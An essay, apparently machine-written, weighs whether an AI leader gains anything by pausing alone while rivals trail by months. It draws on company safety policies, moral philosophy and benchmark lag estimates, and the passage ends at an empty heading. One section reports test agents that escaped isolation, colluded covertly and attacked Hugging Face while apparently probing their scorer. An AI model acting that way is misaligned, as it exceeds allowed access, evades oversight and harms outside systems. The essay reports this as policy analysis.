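# Whether an AI leader gains time by slowing down alone when rivals are close behind

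## Leaders, followers and what restraint means

A company that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) may come to believe that its next systems will be dangerous while knowing that its rivals are only months behind. It can slow down without waiting for anyone else to agree, which is called unilateral restraint. But a rival may soon build whatever the leader declines to build, perhaps with less care. People have argued over whether the leader gains anything by holding back since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in the largest training projects. The question became a practical one for the leading companies in 2026.

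A leader that stops alone seems to delay the arrival of a dangerous system by no more than its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose the leader would finish such a system in June and the rival would finish an equivalent one in October. If the leader stops and the rival continues at the same speed, the first such system appears in October, four months later than it otherwise would. Stopping for longer gains no more time, because the system exists from October whatever the leader does, and by then the leader has also lost its place. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes a similar argument in *When AI builds itself*. It says that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which developer is in front. It adds that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

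That calculation assumes, among other things, that the leader contributes nothing to the rival's speed and that the rival will not change its plans when the leader does. It also treats restraint as a single act, although developers can exercise it in several quite different ways.

### The terms

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones, which can be more capable than anything on the market. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than the GPT-6 Astra it had launched days before, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The leader is the developer, or group of developers, with the most capable systems. A follower's lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's present capability, and the leader's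 lead over that follower is the same length of time. A fast follower has a lag of months, partly because it learns from the leader.

Some of that learning comes from reading papers and seeing what has proved possible. Some of it is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the model's chain of thought (the written-out working that comes before an answer). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that preventing distillation was a secondary reason for hiding it.

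Distillation produces an imitation of a model, while copying the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, gives someone the model itself. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. Companies disagree sharply about both distillation and open-weight releases. Willison (2026) noted that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" while maintaining that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

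Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Pachocki divides it into two questions, whether a system tries to accomplish its immediate goal and whether it follows sound principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unlike anything in its training. He regards the second as the long-term problem, and wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

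Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. People use the term differently, which causes some confusion. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says that AI has not reached that point. Amodei and others also apply it to the partial version already under way.

### The leading developers and their followers

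In mid-September 2026 Connor Martin, a national security specialist interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the top four companies. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest public models, and xAI and Meta were the main American companies behind them. The main followers outside the United States are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), one participant compared scores on a capability index and put Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, about six months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

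### Why the question became urgent in 2026

One cause was AI's growing role in AI research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the best internal model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and such self-estimates tend to be too high. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, though more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. People also still chose OpenAI's research priorities. Even so, if AI multiplies research speed and the leader has the best AI, a lead of a few months could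 mean a much larger difference in capability than it used to.

The other cause was a loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. The agents appeared to be looking mainly for clues to how the automated scorer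 worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. It also warned that many other developers' models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. That warning can support either side of the argument about restraint. If followers will soon have such models, the leader cannot stop them from appearing, but a few months' notice still helps everyone who has to defend a computer system.

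On July 28 employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They also acknowledged that no single laboratory was in a position to ease off, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Within days the heads of several rival companies called for a slowdown.

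### Forms of restraint

People who argue about "a pause" often have different acts in mind, and the lag bears on each of them differently.

The plainest form of restraint is not training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model. Such a pause can be narrow or broad. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, distinguishes a halt to frontier training runs from one that also covers small-scale capabilities research. Under the narrow version, the leader probably loses less time than the pause lasts, since its researchers keep collecting ideas to use when the large runs resume. The narrow version also leaves the leader's existing models on sale, so followers can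 keep learning from them.

A developer may instead train the model and keep it in-house. Followers then have no outputs to distil, so the leader's real lead can grow while its public lead shrinks. The main cost to the developer is lost revenue. Withholding a model protects against misuse by customers, but does little about a model that escapes its developer's control during training or evaluation. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it did the damage while it was being tested.

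A third option is to let the developer sell the model but not use it to build the next one, which would directly limit recursive self-improvement. A waiting period would impose this for a set time, and Amodei has proposed legal speed limits with a similar purpose. How far the developer would fall behind depends on how much AI actually speeds up research. If the real gain is even half the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report, a developer that gave up its newest model for this work would quickly lose ground to a rival that did not. The restriction would also be difficult to define, because ordinary engineering and AI research are hard to tell apart in a company where one model writes most of the code.

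Slowing the whole programme, usually called pacing, means that training continues at a reduced rate. Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and does not mean halting. If a leader six months ahead halves its speed while the follower keeps to its own, it loses the lead after about a year, compared with six months if it stops completely. Its models also keep improving throughout, but each month of pacing delays AI development less than a month of stopping would.

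A leading company that stops for good delays the frontier only once, by the length of its followers' lag. After they pass it, the company can't delay the frontier any further and has no frontier models of its own to study. Supporters of stopping therefore argue for it on other grounds. Their slogan in the debates of late 2026 was "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) defends the simple version of the idea, that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and should ideally tell others to stop too. That argument depends little on the length of the lag. Martin reports a widespread belief in the industry that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible, which makes an indefinite stop look pointless to most of the companies. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible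 and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### A company alone and a country alone

For any of the leading American companies, the nearest rival is probably another American company. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull of August 2026 to a motor race under a caution flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. The difficulty for a company that slows down alone is that no rule stops its rivals from overtaking it. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

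A country that acts alone can bind every developer within its borders, so the lead that matters is the gap between its best developer and the best one abroad, which for the United States is in China. Companies that cooperate can get some of the same benefit without a law, because their joint lead is the gap between them and the best developer outside the group. But a company can act right away, while a government needs rules and a way to enforce them.

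American commentators draw different conclusions from the gap with China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, because the Chinese would not, and if they pulled ahead "nothing else matters". Abu Baker argues that the gap is wide enough for a slowdown of perhaps one month, provided that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google coordinate. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could cover. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) still wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiation. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as the race allowed. A short lead is therefore a good reason to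 doubt that the United States could make the risk very small in that time, but a weaker reason for it to refuse to slow down first.

### What the decision turns on

The first question is how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival of the same kind, whether company or country, with some allowance for models that neither side has released.

The next factor is dependence, the share of a follower's speed that comes from the leader's continuing outputs, publications and demonstrations. The opening example assumed this share was zero. If half of the rival's speed came from the leader, and that half disappeared on the day the leader stopped, the rival's four months of remaining work would take eight. The effect would be smaller if the leader stopped training but kept selling its models and publishing its results.

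The value of the months gained depends on how the leader uses them. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In its pause after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and Irving's plan would also move capability researchers to alignment and product work. For someone who shares Lifland's estimate that many years are needed, four months of such work is only a small part of the total, but it might be far more useful to a developer with a specific fault to repair.

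Rivals' reactions are the hardest part to estimate. They may follow the leader's example, ignore it, or speed up because first place is now within reach. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Bessent is sure that China would not. Both may be correct, since one statement is about a company and the other about a country. In that case, an American company that slowed down first could lead its domestic rivals to slow down too, while a Chinese developer kept closing in on all of them.

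## The argument that someone else will build it

People who think the AI race is dangerous and stay in it often say that someone else would build the same systems if they stopped. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals will soon reach the same capability, whether or not the leader stops.
2. Those rivals will be less careful.
3. A developer that stops loses its influence on safety research, industry norms and government policy.
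4. Therefore, stopping alone makes the world no safer, and may make it less safe.

The lag affects the first premise because it determines how soon someone else would build the system. It also affects the third, since a company that stops keeps its standing for a while and then loses it as others pass. It has no bearing on the second, because a rival four months behind could be more careful than the leader or much less careful.

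The first premise alone supports only the milder conclusion that stopping changes little, and stopping would still cause a delay about as long as the lag. The claim that stopping does harm also requires the second or third premise, and the harm must outweigh whatever people gain from the delay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is a good test case because its original safety policy included a promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that policy, from September 2023, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company set capability thresholds and tied each one to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, deals mainly with people of limited means who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic would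 pause if a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception widened. At first, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version also allowed it if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

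On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states all three premises in one sentence: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently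 suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to rivals, but also to a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

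Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He explains that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve this in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. A company with a lead of only months would fall behind the frontier if it paused for years.

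Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's view of its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop, so they were under heavy pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not think they made any unreasonable calls, but felt the pressure personally. This problem would exist to some degree even if rivals were far behind, because a pause is expensive even for a company with a long lead. It is at least as good a reason to let outsiders judge when a threshold has been crossed as it is to drop the promise to pause.

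### What Anthropic still commits itself to

Version 3.0 came with an appendix on competitors. The text in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
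| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment is a conditional pause that can last as long as the company's own lead. Anthropic therefore accepts that a lead is worth using for a pause, and rejects only a promise to pause without one. But it does not quantify "soon" or "significant". If a competitor four months behind counts as arriving soon, the commitment would never apply to a leader in the same position as the leading companies in 2026.

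"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. Agents that fall well short of this standard can still do serious damage, as those that broke into Hugging Face appear to have done.

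None of the four revisions between February and July restored the old promise. In the most relevant one, in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. Its decision in November to put off pre-training its next model shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and reserve the right to lower it if competitors did not keep up. They say it now starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The company did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

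### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause about its rivals to its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development. The new clause said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

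This clause depends less on forecasting than Anthropic's reasoning does. It applies only after a rival has released something, which anyone can check, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise because of what rivals were likely to do. The clause's weakness is its test of overall risk, because once one dangerous system is on the market, a second can seem to add little risk, and a third even less. Williams and Freund noticed the same problem in Anthropic's old exception, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that it added little risk even when that was false.

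It is unclear whether the clause still stands. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but on August 18 it announced that it was rewriting the document. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The behaviour and abilities of OpenAI's own models prompted the rewrite, not a rival's release.

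### A prediction that helps to come true

Every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. If four companies all continue because each expects the other three to, all four are right, and each has helped make the others' predictions true. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that the fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

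Karnofsky answers that the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see another developer's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". Karnofsky declines to name them, but if even one exists, it will keep going whatever Anthropic predicts or does.

Some rival may well refuse to stop whatever the leader does, but the time a pause could gain then depends on how far behind that rival is. Suppose the nearest rival is two months behind and would stop if the leader did, while the nearest rival that would never stop is ten months behind. The leader's example could then delay the next system by up to ten months, rather than the two months suggested by the nearest rival's lag.

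Anthropic's history suggests that rivals respond to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first. Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have followed, and now worry that companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Defenders of carrying on rely on this kind of influence in their third premise, so they can't treat rivals' behaviour as fixed in their first.

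People who argue that someone else will build the technology can reply that a company gives up little by publishing a policy but a great deal by pausing. Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's pauses later in 2026 are weak evidence against his view, because they were short and followed accidents.

### Who counts as careful

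When Anthropic wrote of "responsible developers" losing their place, it plainly had itself in mind. OpenAI takes a similar view of itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, partly so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. They point to OpenAI's own pause in September, which they say came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

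If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would probably take its place at the front. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace only if they were also among the fastest. So the second premise has to be true of the rival next in line, not just of a reckless developer further back.

Companies also misjudge their own models, which makes their rankings of one another hard to trust. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

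A company could still have good reason to think a rival is careless. Developers publish safety policies and test results, and under its new policy Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports, which outsiders can compare with what its competitors publish. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose. Until independent reviewers can routinely make such comparisons, the second premise will remain the least well supported of the three.

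### Influence and broken promises

The third premise assumes that a developer has influence only while it stays in front. Williams and Freund suggest that stopping can also be influential. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted others to address the collective problem. A Risk Report that found the danger unacceptably high and justified going ahead anyway would not have the same effect.

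In February, Karnofsky argued that a pause could easily backfire. Anthropic had been unable to rule the biological risk in or out since May 2025, and Karnofsky expected companies to spend a long time in that "grey zone", where outsiders would mostly see a unilateral slowdown as a false alarm. But Karnofsky accepted that pausing to sound the alarm could become the best option if the evidence and the politics changed. The Hugging Face attack came five months later, so a company that paused over the danger of losing control of its agents could now point to a real case. The objection is therefore somewhat weaker for loss of control, but as strong as before for biological weapons.

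Breaking a promise also reduces influence. Some critics recalled Anthropic employees repeatedly telling them that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that changing the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that, but says the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Replying to critics, Karnofsky guessed that their complaints had some truth but had seen few specifics about who promised what.

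Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. That is a fair defence of the revision, but it does not repair the company's credibility, which matters a good deal when its remaining commitments depend on how it judges its own lead. Williams and Freund also argue that, by Anthropic's own logic, if one company cannot solve the problem alone, it should be pushing harder for regulation than it has. Karnofsky agrees that the world cannot leave the matter to the companies.

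### The ethics of being replaceable

Even if all three premises are true, they may not excuse the developer. Philosophers usually begin with Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. One of Glover's examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that someone else will do it anyway.

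Glover took this excuse seriously, since anyone who judges acts by their results has to ask what difference an act makes. But people often count the results badly. They leave out side effects, such as when one person's act encourages others, who then encourage more. They also treat very small harms as no harm at all. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but by the end the villagers have no lunch. For AI, the point about side effects is much the same as the objection that each company's prediction helps to make itself true. The point about small harms means that even a delay of a few months counts.

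Some people reject judging an act by the difference it makes to the outcome. Glover discussed a principle taken from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to bring an evil into the world even if it will come anyway. Glover was wary of the principle because it can put a person's own moral purity ahead of everyone else's welfare.

The philosopher Bernard Williams was more sympathetic to refusal. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. As in the second premise, if George declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams denied that George should obviously accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, beyond their responsibility for what they fail to prevent.

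Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a reply that does not depend on the value of avoiding personal involvement in harm. In his example, two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. Neither person made a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By this standard, if several AI companies could have avoided a disaster together, none is excused because the others would have continued. The standard gives less guidance to a company that has tried to persuade the others and failed.

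George's situation also differs from an AI company's in a way that weakens the company's excuse. The laboratory had only one post, so by taking it George would have kept the zealous chemist out. When a leading AI company carries on, its rival still builds a second system a few months later.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful leader's system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 12% chance, and the two risks are independent. If the leader stops, the total risk is 12%. If both go ahead, it is nearly 14%. To break even, the leader would have to use its position to bring the rival's risk down to about 10%, which seems possible. If the leader's own risk were 10% instead of 2%, it would have to bring the rival's down to about 2%.

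The rival's carelessness is therefore a reason to continue only if the leader can reduce the resulting risk, for instance by spreading better safety methods or by building defences before the rival's system arrives. The calculation leaves out any benefit from the delay, and including it would strengthen the case for stopping.

A dispute in late 2026 over calls for developers to stop unilaterally involved a similar argument. The essayist Scott Alexander would prefer that everyone pause, or failing that, that the most safety-minded companies do. But if neither pause is possible, he does not think the better side should surrender. He compares the choice to voting for the less bad of two political parties. He also says people would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quotes these comparisons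 in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*.

Pace prefers other comparisons. In one, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a company that worked on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's and slightly smarter about safety.

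The two sets of analogies differ over how dangerous the better side is. Alexander's voter can accept a victory by the less bad party, whereas in Pace's last example either company's success could kill everyone. Which set fits better depends largely on whether the leader's own risk is closer to 2% or to 10%. Pace's militia example also leaves the decision to a government that could arrest both groups, and no AI company has that power over its rivals.

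The doomsday company case also differs because Pace is asking what an employee should do. An employee who resigns usually leaves a vacancy for someone else to fill, as George would have done, so the argument that someone else will do the work applies better to the employee than to the company.

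## Measuring how far rivals trail

Anyone can use published scores to test the claim that rivals will soon match the leader, at least for released models. The closest American competitor is usually weeks behind, and the best Chinese developer about six months.

### From a score to a lag

If a follower releases a model on date D that scores S on a capability index, and the leader first had a model scoring at least S on date T, the follower's lag is D − T. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies this formula to open models going back to 2023.

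Most of the difficulty in measuring the gap lies in building an index of capability. A single test soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). For each test, the method fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's general capability to its expected score. The curve's position reflects how hard the test is, and its steepness reflects how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. Fitting all the tests and models together gives each model one number, so two models can be compared even if they were never given the same tests. The units are arbitrary: Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point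 corresponds to a little under four weeks of progress.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23, 2026, and a commenter in Abu Baker's thread gives its score as 162. The commenter adds that GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to exceed that score, on April 23, so the lag is six months.

Epoch AI confirms the April date, but it scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 in its June data, just short of 162, and at 159.35 in its May data. Old scores change because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests. It also switched to a new statistical model on November 4, shortly before the comment appeared. The six-month lag is right if both of the commenter's scores came from the same version of the index. But someone who looked up 162 in the June data would find that no model had yet reached it, and would conclude that the lag was at most a little over four months. A difference of less than one point on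 the index therefore changes the estimated lag by nearly two months.

The frontier jumps when a new model comes out and stands still until the next one. A follower looks its best on release days, so Epoch AI's estimates average the lag over every day in a period instead of counting only those days. Epoch also allows for error in the scores by resampling its test results many times and refitting the index each time. It treats a follower as level with an older leading model if the follower comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, a generous rule that shortens the lag.

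The formula gives the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Someone considering a pause also wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two times are equal only if the follower covers those points as fast as the leader did. A follower 8 points behind needs about seven months at the frontier's usual 14 points a year, but nearly ten months at 10 points a year and less than five at 20.

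### The leading American companies

Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest score on each day since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, each did so for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024 and was then overtaken by another OpenAI model, o1, which led for 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, so some of the short leads may not reflect real differences in performance.

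Applying D − T to individual models in the June data gives a fuller picture:

| Model | Release | Score | First rival model to score as high | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 9, 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23, 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 19, 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 8, 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 4 months |
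| Grok 4.3 Beta (xAI) | April 17, 2026 | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025, or earlier | At least 8 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 19, 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16, 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 7 months |

Most of these pairs are less than half a point apart, and the error margins are wide (GPT-5.5 Pro's runs from 158 to 170), so any one lag could easily be off by a couple of months. Google's two-week lag also understates how far it trails, because it had released nothing better by mid-June, when OpenAI was six points ahead.

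Still, the table shows that "the leading American companies" are not equally close. Anthropic and OpenAI were within weeks of each other. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, they still held the top two places in November, with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta was about four months back. xAI, which Connor Martin counted among the top four companies, was further behind on this measure than either of the Chinese developers.

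### Open-weight models

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and late May 2026. The second figure would have been six months if Epoch had counted an open model as catching up only when its score was strictly higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At the frontier's usual pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so six months looks like a better summary than four.

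More recent estimates for particular skills are also longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In September, the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a cyber lag of four to seven months.

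The cyber figures are most relevant to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but a rival half a year behind can already be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The usual estimates of the lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on the nine tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on the eight with private ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more aggressively to well-known tests, as Epoch AI also suspects.

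### China

Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 through December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. This lag overlaps heavily with the open-weight lag, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months, which the US government's AI testing centre had assessed as recently as April. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the lead was six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

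The testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. That score is comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to the company's *Kimi K3* (2026). Those models were seven and twelve weeks old when K3 came out, so K3's lag on this index was two to three months, which is short but longer than a couple of weeks.

K3.1 Pro's six-month lag in October suggests that July's headlines were premature. It doesn't mean that China fell back over the summer, because the figure comes from a different index. Abu Baker also cites a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to dispute the idea that Chinese models are only one to three months behind. Abu Baker had attributed that forecast to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, but the commenter pointed out that the scenario put the leading Chinese developer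 about six months behind in mid-2026. In the scenario, that lag shrinks to two months only after an American model is stolen.

Stanford's annual AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) presents this as near parity. But converting a difference in scores into a lag in time requires knowing how fast the scores rise. On Epoch's scale, a gap of 8 points out of 161 is only 5%, yet it represents about seven months of progress.

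### Why the estimates disagree

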